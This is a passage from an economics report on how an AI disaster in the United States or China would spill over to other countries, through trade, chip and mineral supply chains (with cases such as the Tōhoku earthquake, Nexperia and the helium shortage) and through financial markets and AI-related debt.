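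These gains also look small beside the losses a bad disaster could cause. The invented third country from earlier has an income of $1 trillion and a loss of 6 percent. If it exports $200 billion of goods that compete with those of the country of origin, a 6.4 percent increase in those exports would add $12.8 billion, or 1.3 percent of its income, even if none of the money went on imported materials. That would offset about a fifth of its loss.

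Third countries would probably fare worse after a disaster than they did under the tariffs. The tariffs made Chinese goods more expensive, but Americans kept their jobs and went on shopping. After a disaster in the United States, Americans would buy less from everyone. The study measures exports, not living standards, and it doesn't show what one great power gains from the other's misfortune, because the tariffs targeted both the United States and China. The evidence that outsiders can gain is therefore much stronger for third countries than for the rival.

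### Falling behind as the greater fear

In September 2026, when several AI executives were calling for slower AI development, some American politicians treated losing the race to China as the main danger. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that rushing safety laws through would hand the race to China, which he called "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that only China was happy about. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) reports all three remarks.

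Executives were more ambivalent. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", but to gain time to slow down safely. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that Americans were discussing. According to Mint, he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks, though he also spoke of the need for balance. China's government has rejected calls for a slowdown, which Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News it sees as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

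These remarks suggest that *w* is well above zero in both capitals, and more clearly so in Washington. They express priorities, and none includes an estimate of spillover. Johnson did not say how much an American accident would harm China, or a Chinese one the United States, and he could be right that the race is important but badly wrong about either harm. Cruz's joke, taken literally, even means that he would rather the disaster be American.

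Xi Jinping has put more weight on the accident itself. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he called on countries to work together to keep it under human control. This may mean that the Chinese government would see little good in an American disaster. It may equally reflect fear of a Chinese one, since a government that values order has reason to worry about its own AI systems whatever happens in the United States.

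## How the shock would travel through chip and component supply

A disaster confined to one great power hurts its customers abroad only if they need something they cannot soon get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the most likely example, because only a handful of companies make them and a replacement factory takes years to build. But most of the companies that do the hardest manufacturing steps are neither American nor Chinese, so a disaster confined to the United States or China would leave their factories standing.

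### The path of one AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, designed the Blackwell processor, which AI developers bought in huge numbers in 2025. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with design software, a market dominated by two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German group Siemens, which runs its chip software business mainly from the United States. Nvidia has no chip factory of its own, so it sends the finished design to TSMC in Taiwan.

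TSMC uses light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML buys the machines' mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes the light sources in San Diego. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coating and about half of the world's wafers. The machines that add and etch away layers of the chip come mainly from the United States and Japan.

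A wafer spends about three months in the factory. TSMC then mounts the processor on a base next to stacks of fast memory, a step called packaging. Most of the memory comes from SK Hynix in South Korea, and the insulating film in the base comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. TSMC made its first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

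Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea do the steps that are hardest to replace. All four lie outside the United States and China, the likely countries of origin, though a war over Taiwan could still disrupt its production. The United States supplies the design, the software and many of the machines. China contributes little to this chip apart from raw materials and circuit boards, but it matters much more for cheaper chips and for the rest of the server.

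### What would stop, and how soon

The timings below are rough estimates based on inventory sizes and past supply interruptions. They apply to a disaster that stops ordinary business across much of the country where it happens.

| Country of origin | What stops | When factories elsewhere would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Design software and support | Within weeks for new designs; chips already in production could continue |
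| United States | Spare parts and repairs for factory machines | Weeks to months |
| United States | Helium and very pure quartz | Months, once stocks run down |
| United States | Light sources for new lithography machines | A year or more, as factories stop expanding |
| China | Simple chips that Chinese plants package | Weeks |
| China | Circuit boards and other server parts | Weeks |
| China | Rare-earth magnets | One or two months |
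| China | Gallium, germanium and tungsten | Months |

A disaster in the United States would be slow to affect chip production in Taiwan. TSMC already has the designs for the chips it is making and could keep making them as long as somebody paid. Stocks of materials would also help. Most of the very pure quartz that wafer makers need for melting silicon comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks and chip production did not visibly suffer.

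Other countries would feel a disaster in China sooner than one in the United States, but mostly in cheaper products. China would have less to lose than others from an American disaster, because American export rules already keep it from buying the best chips and many of the machines used to make them.

The effect on supply would also depend on the type of disaster. An AI system that wrecked corporate networks would do more damage to Synopsys than to a helium plant in Wyoming, while a long power cut could stop both.

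### Why a cheap part can cause a large loss

The standard starting point for estimating such losses is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy,

*d* log *Y* = *λ* × *d* log *A*.

Here *Y* is total output, *A* is the productivity of one producer or industry, and *λ* is its sales divided by the country's output. For small changes, *d* log is roughly a percentage change. Chipmakers sold nearly $800 billion of chips in 2025, equal to about 0.7 percent of world output. If all of them became 10 percent less productive, world output would fall by about 0.07 percent, whatever the chips are used for. The theorem holds because the price of a chip measures what one more or one fewer is worth to the buyer.

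*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that Hulten's theorem breaks down for large shocks. Walmart and American electricity producers each have sales worth about 4 percent of American output, so the theorem implies that losing a large part of either would do the same damage. Losing electricity would do more, because shoppers can go to another store but factories can't run without power.

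When an input is hard to replace, buyers bid up its price by more than its quantity falls, and its share of spending rises. Baqaee and Farhi correct for this by using the average of the share before and after the shock:

Δ log *Y* ≈ ½ × (*λ* before + *λ* after) × Δ log *A*.

In the oil crises of the 1970s, the supply shock was about 13 percent, and crude oil's share rose from 1.8 to 7.6 percent of world output. Hulten's formula gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output, and the corrected formula gives 0.61 percent.

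The size of the correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how far buyers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If *σ* is 1, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of an input makes them use about 10 percent less of it relative to everything else. If *σ* is 0, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, like engines and cars. Suppose an input accounts for a share *s* of national income and only a fraction *q* of it remains. In a simple model with one such input, output falls to

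[*s* × *q*^*ρ* + (1 − *s*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

For an input worth 1.2 percent of income, roughly the weight of natural gas in Germany before 2022, losing 30 percent of the supply would have these effects:

| Elasticity *σ* | Loss of national income |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 0.03 | 20% |
| 0 | 30% |

The elasticity of substitution hardly affects the size of the loss when it is between 0.2 and 1, but near zero it matters more than anything else. People who disagree about whether a missing part would be a nuisance or a catastrophe may therefore disagree only about the value of this elasticity, which is small and hard to measure.

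The size of the loss also changes over time. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats Hulten's theorem as a long-run result. If a technology that accounts for 20 percent of all spending becomes 10 percent less productive, workers move towards it and total output falls by 2 percent. In the short run, before workers move, the loss depends on the value of all the finished goods that need the missing part. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) adds that prices take time to adjust and some firms default on their debts in the meantime, which can also push the loss above Hulten's figure.

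Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry can usually replace one another, but industries tend to depend on one another. If an accident destroyed only Cadence, its customers would move to Synopsys, but a national disaster could destroy both. ASML has no competitor for its best machines, so losing it would be like losing a whole industry.

### The Tōhoku earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami that struck northeastern Japan on 11 March 2011 are the best available test of how a national disaster travels through supply chains, because they came without warning and directly damaged only one country. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied how the disaster affected firms in the United States. They linked daily customs records to ownership data to identify the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which import many of their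 parts from Japan. Monthly output figures for single firms did not exist, so they used shipments to Canada and Mexico as a stand-in for output.

The subsidiaries' output fell as soon as their imports did, and by about the same proportion. From this the economists estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between different materials and 0.03 between materials and the combination of labour and machinery. For other American firms that bought parts from Japan, the elasticity between materials was higher, at 0.42 to 0.62. One reason may be that a subsidiary buys mostly from its parent company, often parts that nobody else makes.

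The earthquake's effect on the American economy was measurable but small. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points in March, American imports from Japan by about 20 points in April, and American manufacturing output by roughly one point. All three had largely recovered by July. Even if the earthquake caused the whole drop in American output, that drop was only about a fifteenth the size of Japan's in percentage points. This easily counts as a shared loss under the weakest test, but not as a comparable one.

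Boehm and colleagues warn that an elasticity is specific to the length and type of shock from which it was estimated. Japan's largest ports reopened within days, so firms could reasonably wait for their usual parts instead of looking for substitutes. In a longer stoppage, firms would search harder for substitutes, but they would also run out of stock.

Inside Japan the damage spread much further. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, found that sales suffered at firms outside the disaster area that had suppliers or customers inside it, and at firms that dealt with those firms only indirectly. An earlier version of the study found that when a firm in the area went out of business, sales fell at customers two and three links down the chain, whereas the NotPetya losses had faded after one link. Using a model of the whole economy that included these effects, Carvalho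 and colleagues estimated that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off Japan's growth, or close to $30 billion.

The disaster area was too small to explain this by itself. In Jesus College, Cambridge's *Research shows how supply chain disruptions increased the economic impact*, Vasco Carvalho describes it as an area of fishing, some manufacturing and a nuclear plant. But firms in the study tended to find new trading partners when their old ones were in the disaster area, so some substitution had started even within this short period.

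### Missing chips and idle car plants

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 began when carmakers misjudged demand. They cancelled orders at the start of the pandemic, and by the time buyers came back, computer and phone makers had booked the factories. Accidents then made the shortage worse. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power in Texas and stopped chip plants belonging to Samsung, the Dutch company NXP and the German company Infineon. Samsung needed more than a month to get its plant back to normal. In March a fire damaged a plant in Japan that supplied carmakers.

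In a survey published in 2022, the US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that, because of the chip shortage, carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue. Many of the missing chips cost a few dollars or less.

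These figures overstate the harm in one way, since lost revenue is not the same as lost income, and several carmakers made high profits by charging more for the cars they did build. But the world's chipmakers sold more chips in 2021 than ever before. Car plants stood idle because supply didn't keep up with rising demand, and an actual fall in supply could be worse.

In 2025 a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, split the company's supply chain. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips such as transistors. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that Nexperia made its wafers mainly in Germany and Britain and packaged the chips in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. About 70 percent of its shipments left from its plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in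 China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

In late September 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia, and a court took control of the company away from its Chinese owner, Wingtech, because officials feared that Wingtech would move technology to China. China's government then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Within weeks, carmakers in Europe and the United States ran short of parts, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. China let civilian shipments resume in November. The European Union was worried enough to consider lifting new sanctions on another Chinese chipmaker, according to CNews' *Китай наносит ответный удар* (2026).

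The other half of the company also lost its supplies when the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. The Chinese managers began looking for replacements in the last quarter of 2025, but in its report for the first half of 2026 Wingtech still expected the shortage of transistor wafers to narrow only gradually from mid-year. Finding new suppliers took most of a year, even for some of the simplest chips. Nexperia is now claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain in China (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). As at Kobe, customers and suppliers who adjust to a disruption may not return when it ends.

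The Nexperia dispute is a reasonable guide to the first weeks of a disaster in China, but it involved only one company. After a disaster, carmakers could not buy from Nexperia's Chinese competitors instead, and no government could end the shortage by signing an agreement.

### China's mineral controls

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, and it dominates the production of gallium and germanium, which go into specialised chips and fibre optics. Since 2023 its government has restricted exports of these metals in several steps, some of which it has put on hold:

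| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium exports to any country (2023) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (December 2024) | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users and uses |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, processing technology and some battery materials (October 2025) | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

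VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) report the two extensions. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter, notes that the licences still in force cover dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for magnets in electric cars and missiles. The pauses may not last, because China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November after new American restrictions on chip technology.

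In May 2025, a month after China introduced its rare-earth licences, Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it had too few magnets. Losing gallium and germanium is estimated to cost much less. In 2024 the US Geological Survey calculated that a complete Chinese ban on both would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. Both markets are so small that even a steep price rise costs little as long as the most important users can still buy.

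Buyers can also get around an export ban. Customs data that Reuters examined in 2025 suggest that Chinese antimony kept reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico despite China's ban. A disaster that stopped Chinese refineries would leave nothing to reroute, so it would probably do more damage than the bans did. But an AI disaster might not stop the refineries, and China's government would want the income from exports.

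### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 disruption to helium supply was, in theory, close to the worst case for chipmakers, who use helium to cool wafers and remove impurities and have no good substitute. The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in February and trapped about a third of the world's supply in the Persian Gulf. In March, Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan plant, which the Qataris say will need at least three years to return to full operation, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

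Chipmakers in the countries that matter most to AI depended heavily on Qatar for rare gases such as helium. Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases there in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea got 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar (The Korea Herald, *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks*). Korean industry officials said in March that stocks would last a few months and that recycling could cover only about a fifth of demand. Testing gas from a new supplier can take months.

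The feared stoppages apparently did not happen. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), published in November, quotes an expert who knew of no chip plant that had shut down, and SK Hynix expected almost no effect. Nobody seems to have made a good estimate of how much the closure reduced chip output, if at all, and companies have a reason to reassure their investors. Still, nine months is longer than Korean chipmakers said their stocks would last.

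The United States replaced part of the missing helium by raising its exports 70 percent, and users outside the chip industry probably got less. The chip industry takes about a fifth of the world's helium, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*, and its products are valuable enough that it can pay almost any price for the gas. A University of Chicago chemist's supplier offered him half of what he had used the year before, and he had to consider which of his laboratory's magnets to give up.

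Chipmakers' switch to American helium has made a disaster in the United States more dangerous for chip supply. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. If a disaster cut off that supply before Ras Laffan recovers, chipmakers would have to turn to a few smaller producers, such as Algeria and Russia.

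### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas is the best-documented case of a feared shortage that did limited harm. Russia supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas imports before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That spring, Germans argued about whether they could do without Russian gas. Martin Brudermüller, who ran the chemical company BASF, warned that a sudden stop could destroy the whole economy. The consulting firm Prognos estimated in a study for Bavarian employers that it could cut output by more than 12 percent over half a year.

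*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated a much smaller loss, between 0.5 and 3 percent of output, from a complete stop of Russian energy imports. The study used the model that Baqaee had developed with Farhi and checked it with a simpler calculation like the one in the table of elasticities above. The upper end of the range allowed for very low elasticities and added a margin for effects that the model left out. Critics doubted that chemical plants and glassworks could replace gas at all, which amounts to setting the elasticity at zero.

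Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reviews the earlier forecasts of the effects. Between July 2022 and March 2023 Germans used about 20 percent less gas than normal, with industry saving more than households. Output fell sharply in the industries that use the most gas, but the rest of manufacturing held up, and the economy as a whole had only a mild downturn that winter. Two of the three economists had worked on the 2022 forecast, so they were assessing their own work, but the national statistics also show nothing like the predicted collapse.

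Firms adjusted in ways that engineers studying a single plant could easily miss. Some switched to oil, and fertiliser makers bought ammonia from abroad instead of making it from gas. Importers found other sources of gas, including shipments of liquefied gas. A warm winter helped, and the government set aside up to €200 billion to cushion high prices, so taxpayers bore part of the cost.

Europeans outbid poorer buyers for liquefied gas to replace their lost supply, and Pakistan and Bangladesh, which could not afford enough, had long power cuts. If governments competed for scarce chips, rich countries would probably leave poorer ones short in the same way.

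Natural gas is easier to replace than most of what a chip factory needs. One cargo can substitute for another, while a chipmaker has to test each new process gas or wafer for months, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Germany also had half a year between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the final gas cut-off to fill its storage sites. An AI disaster might give no warning, in which case companies would have to rely on the stocks they already held. Korean chipmakers had several months of helium when the Strait of Hormuz closed, but the typical chip buyer in 2021 had less than five days of chips.

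## How the shock would travel through financial markets

Share prices move within minutes of bad news, whereas chip factories can work from stock for weeks or months after a supplier fails. People abroad could lose money on an American AI disaster without ever having bought an AI product, because their pension funds own shares in American technology companies. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), lists incidents involving the most advanced AI models among the events that could shake investors. She warns that in a severe market fall "the losses could spread around the world".

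### From share prices to spending abroad

Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it. In the simplest textbook formula,

price = next year's payout / (return that investors demand − growth that they expect).

If investors demand a return of 7 percent a year and expect a company's payout to grow by 5 percent a year indefinitely, they will pay 50 times next year's payout for its shares. If a disaster makes them demand 7.5 percent and expect growth of 4.5 percent, the price falls by a third, even if next year's payout stays the same. For a company with expected growth of only 2 percent, the same half-point changes cut the price by a sixth. AI companies' shares are especially sensitive to such changes because much of their value comes from profits that investors expect many years from now.

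A modest accident could therefore cause a very large financial loss. If an AI system did $30 billion of damage and investors concluded that governments would switch off the most advanced models for years, stock markets could lose trillions of dollars in value. Investors could also largely ignore the accident, as they do most industrial accidents.

Foreign owners of American shares lose the same percentage as American owners, and more if the dollar also falls. If American shares fall 45 percent and the dollar falls 10 percent against the euro, a shareholder in the eurozone loses about half.

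A fall in share prices can force investors who have borrowed to buy shares to sell them. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows another $100 to buy $200 of shares, and has promised to hold no more than twice its own money in shares. After a 10 percent fall, its shares are worth $180, which leaves $80 of its own money after subtracting the debt. It may now hold only $160 of shares, so it sells $20 of them into a falling market. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the amount that hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds) borrow from their brokers to invest in shares rose by about 40 percent in a year. A hedge fund that loses money on chip shares may also sell government bonds to raise cash, which spreads the fall to markets unrelated to AI.

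Lenders then become cautious and charge companies higher interest rates, including foreign companies that have no connection with AI. These companies put off building and hiring. Households that feel poorer also spend less. Studies of American households typically find that they cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose.

### Who owns American and Chinese shares

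The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, accounts for about half the value of the world's listed shares. By the Bank of England's count, AI companies make up about half of that index, up from a quarter in 2022. Roughly a quarter of the value of the world's listed shares is therefore in American companies tied to AI.

Foreigners own a large part of the US stock market. The US Treasury's survey of June 2024 found that they held about $31 trillion of American shares and bonds, of which about $17 trillion was shares. If those shares kept pace with the S&P 500, which rose by about a third over the next two years, they were worth around $23 trillion by mid-2026.

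Foreign exposure to China is far smaller than to the United States. According to China's own accounts, foreigners held roughly $2 trillion of its shares and bonds in 2024. This figure leaves out most holdings in Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest Chinese AI developers, because they are legally Cayman Islands companies. Including them would raise the total considerably, but it would still be a small fraction of foreign holdings in the United States. Foreigners own only about 4 percent of the shares listed in mainland China, compared with nearly a fifth of American shares.

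China, the rival, is also much less exposed than most third countries. Its government limits how much citizens can invest abroad, so the country owns few American shares for its size. The table gives rough estimates of the direct effect of a 45 percent fall in American share prices, assuming that owners cut yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost. Bank of England staff assumed a fall of that size in a scenario described below.

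| Owner | American shares held | Loss | Cut in yearly spending, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | $23 trillion | $10 trillion | 0.3% |
| Norway, through its state investment fund | $800 billion | $360 billion | 2% |
| China | $300 billion | $135 billion | 0.02% |

Norway is an extreme case because it has saved its oil income in a fund worth about four times its yearly output. Its government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year, so the 3-cent rule fits it well. For other countries, the direct effect is small compared with the paper loss, and credit is the larger danger.

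Credit also spreads an American shock further than a Chinese one, because banks, companies and governments around the world borrow in dollars far more than in yuan. Outside the United States, borrowers other than banks owe about $13 trillion in dollars. If American lenders withdraw, those borrowers need dollars that their own central banks cannot print. Poorer countries are particularly exposed because, as the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (April 2026) found, foreign funds and similar investors there react more strongly to world events than local investors do.

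A Chinese disaster could still frighten investors everywhere, particularly if they took it as a sign that the world's second-largest economy was about to shrink. But few would lose much on Chinese assets themselves.

### The debt behind the data centres

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought a collapse of the AI boom was unlikely to cause a crisis across the financial system. He saw no "enormous links from the debt channel", according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. Companies were then paying for most of their data centres out of profits.

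The five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle), have since borrowed heavily. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) gives a figure of about $450 billion for all AI debt by the start of October. Georgieva puts the hyperscalers' share of new bonds from companies with good credit ratings at 10 percent, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier.

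Many of the deals are circular. A cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend money on the cloud company's computers. IMF staff reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023 and found that they involved, in total, about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). If a disaster ruined one developer, its investors would lose their stake, the cloud company would lose a customer, and lenders who had relied on that customer's payments might lose money too.

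The Bank of England found that most of the debt so far has paid for buildings and runs for more than ten years. Newer chips can make a data centre out of date much sooner. In an ordinary slump, a lender could at least take over the data centre and rent it out at a lower price. If a government ordered all advanced AI systems to shut down, the lender might have nobody to rent it to.

It is hard to know who would bear these losses. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI projects received 34 percent of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2024. Insurers and pension savers in many countries supply the money in these funds. The effects already cross borders on a small scale. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed selling shares to the public during a fall in AI shares and bonds in October 2026, according to the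 Chinese news site 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

Banks look safer than they did before 2008. The IMF tested them against an AI slowdown combined with trouble in bond markets, and most had enough capital to absorb the losses. But banks holding 22 percent of the world's bank assets were weak in the test, up from 18 percent in 2025, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The hyperscalers also entered the boom with a lot of cash, although it is shrinking.

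### What insurance would carry abroad

Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, and the largest reinsurers are European. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, claims came to around $40 billion, and Munich Re, Swiss Re and the Lloyd's market in London were among the biggest payers. An AI disaster confined to the United States could cause financial losses in Europe the same way, but only from damage that was insured.

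Insurers would probably cover little of the damage from an AI disaster. Companies worldwide pay only about $15 billion a year for cyber insurance, half the cost of the cheapest disaster on Apollo's "bounded" list. In late 2025, some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies. Insurers may also dispute claims under existing policies for years. After NotPetya, Merck's insurers refused claims of $1.4 billion, arguing that the Russian attack was an act of war. The two sides settled only in 2024, after New Jersey courts had ruled for Merck.

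The exclusions would keep more of the loss in the country of origin, but they wouldn't fully protect foreign insurers, which also own shares and lend to data centres.

### What a fall in AI shares would cost

Economists have made several estimates of what would happen if AI share prices collapsed. Most assume that disappointing profits trigger the collapse, and none includes the other damage from an AI disaster, such as lost output or services. According to 凤凰网, the IMF did mention a loss of control over advanced AI as one event that could start its worst scenario in October 2026.

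The earliest of these scenarios is from October 2025, and the IMF (2026) returned to it in January. Also in October, the Bank of England's financial policy committee warned that the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025*, 2025). Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist who had just left the IMF's second-highest post, published her own calculation in The Economist, and the Catalan newspaper Ara reprinted the essay. Finviz quotes her main figures, and Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026) reports an update from May. The news report *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) is the most useful account of the IMF's latest scenario because it separates the American loss from the world's.

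| Estimate | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Fall as steep as the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 | Losses of over $20 trillion for American households and about $15 trillion for foreigners |
| Gopinath, May 2026 | Similar fall | About 2.5 points off American output |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | American shares fall 45% over 18 months, interest margins on company debt rise by 3.5 points, the dollar weakens | British output 2.2 points lower |
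| IMF, October 2026 | Sharp fall in AI investment, steep fall in asset prices | By 2028, output 1.1% lower worldwide and 1.8% lower in the United States |

Other reports give different figures for the IMF's 2026 work. 凤凰网, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reports that growth in 2028 would fall by up to 1.3 percentage points. Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reports that a decline in AI investment would reduce world output by 0.4 percent by 2028. The figures may describe different scenarios, or one may measure growth in a single year and the other the level of output.

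The IMF's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss would spread to other countries. The IMF usually weights countries by purchasing power, which gives the United States about 15 percent of world output. If it did so here, losses of 1.1 percent worldwide and 1.8 percent in the United States imply a loss of about 1 percent in the other countries combined. That is a little more than half the US loss in proportion to income, a much larger share than in the Tōhoku earthquake.

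Part of this loss would come through trade, because Asian countries sell the hardware for American data centres. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80 percent higher than a year before, mainly because of AI. The IMF's scenario also includes a loss of faith in AI everywhere. If investors instead concluded that only American AI was dangerous, the United States would bear more of the loss and other countries less. A deputy director of the IMF's research department thought a global recession unlikely even in the IMF's scenario.

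The Bank of England estimates that higher interest margins account for about half of the fall in British output, or 1.1 points, and equity markets for about 36 percent, or 0.8 points. British indices contain few AI companies, so Britain would suffer mostly because borrowing would become more expensive for everyone. The Bank judged that British banks could withstand the shock, since it was milder than their stress tests. But its staff found that the government bond market kept working in their scenario, and they noted that the consequences could have been worse if it had not.

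Gopinath's estimate that foreigners would lose $15 trillion looks high. They owned perhaps $20 trillion of American shares when she wrote, so prices would have to fall by about three quarters. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell that far after 2000, but the S&P 500 fell by about half. Her figure may also include American businesses that foreign companies own outright. The losses she estimates would be about twice as large, relative to income outside the United States, as those in the dot-com crash. If foreigners cut their spending by 3 cents a year for each dollar lost, a $15 trillion loss would reduce it by about $450 billion a year, or roughly 0.5 percent of those countries' income, before any effects on credit or trade.

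### 2008, August 2015 and DeepSeek

The 2008 crisis is the clearest case of an American loss that reached almost everyone. American households stopped repaying risky mortgages that banks had packaged into bonds and sold around the world. A German bank needed rescuing in the summer of 2007, more than a year before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. After Lehman's failure, banks everywhere stopped trusting one another. In 2009 American output fell by about 2.5 percent, while German and Japanese output fell by more than 5 percent, largely because world trade collapsed.

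Losses on borrowed money caused most of this damage. American shares lost about half their value in the dot-com crash, but the recession of 2001 was mild because investors had mostly bought the shares with their own money. In 2025 the AI boom looked more like the dot-com boom than the one before the 2008 crisis, but several hundred billion dollars of new debt a year has since made it somewhat more like the latter.

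China came through the 2008 financial crisis far better than the United States, where it began. China's exports fell, but its government announced a spending programme of 4 trillion yuan, about an eighth of yearly output, and the economy still grew by more than 9 percent in 2009. Chinese output, measured in dollars, rose from about a quarter of America's in 2007 to two fifths in 2010. Fast growth and a rising yuan would have narrowed the gap anyway, so the crisis explains only part of the change. Still, a disaster that begins in one country and harms most others can leave that country's rival in a stronger position.

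The Chinese sell-off of 2015 is a case of a shock travelling in the opposite direction, from China to the United States and Europe. Shares in Shanghai fell about a third between mid-June and early July, but American shares barely moved. The Chinese authorities let more than a thousand companies suspend trading and told state investors to buy. On 11 August the central bank unexpectedly devalued the yuan, and foreign investors began to fear that the Chinese economy was weaker than official statistics showed. On 24 August, Shanghai shares fell 8.5 percent, European shares more than 5 percent and the S&P 500 almost 4 percent. The S&P 500 lost 11 percent in about a week.

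Very few of the Americans who sold had lost money on Chinese shares. They sold because they expected China to buy less and didn't know what its government would do next. American shares recovered by early November. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, put off raising interest rates in September, partly because of the turmoil abroad. When its economists later modelled a Chinese slump, they also expected it to reach the United States mainly through financial markets. The comparison between July and August suggests that a Chinese AI disaster would move foreign markets a lot only if it cast doubt on the whole Chinese economy. Secrecy about the accident would make such doubt more likely.

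On 27 January 2025, bad news that concerned only American AI also lowered share prices abroad. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a model that came close to the best American ones and apparently cost much less to train. Investors wondered whether anyone would need so many expensive chips. Nvidia fell 17 percent and lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Among suppliers abroad, ASML fell about 7 percent and Siemens Energy, a German maker of power equipment, fell 20 percent.

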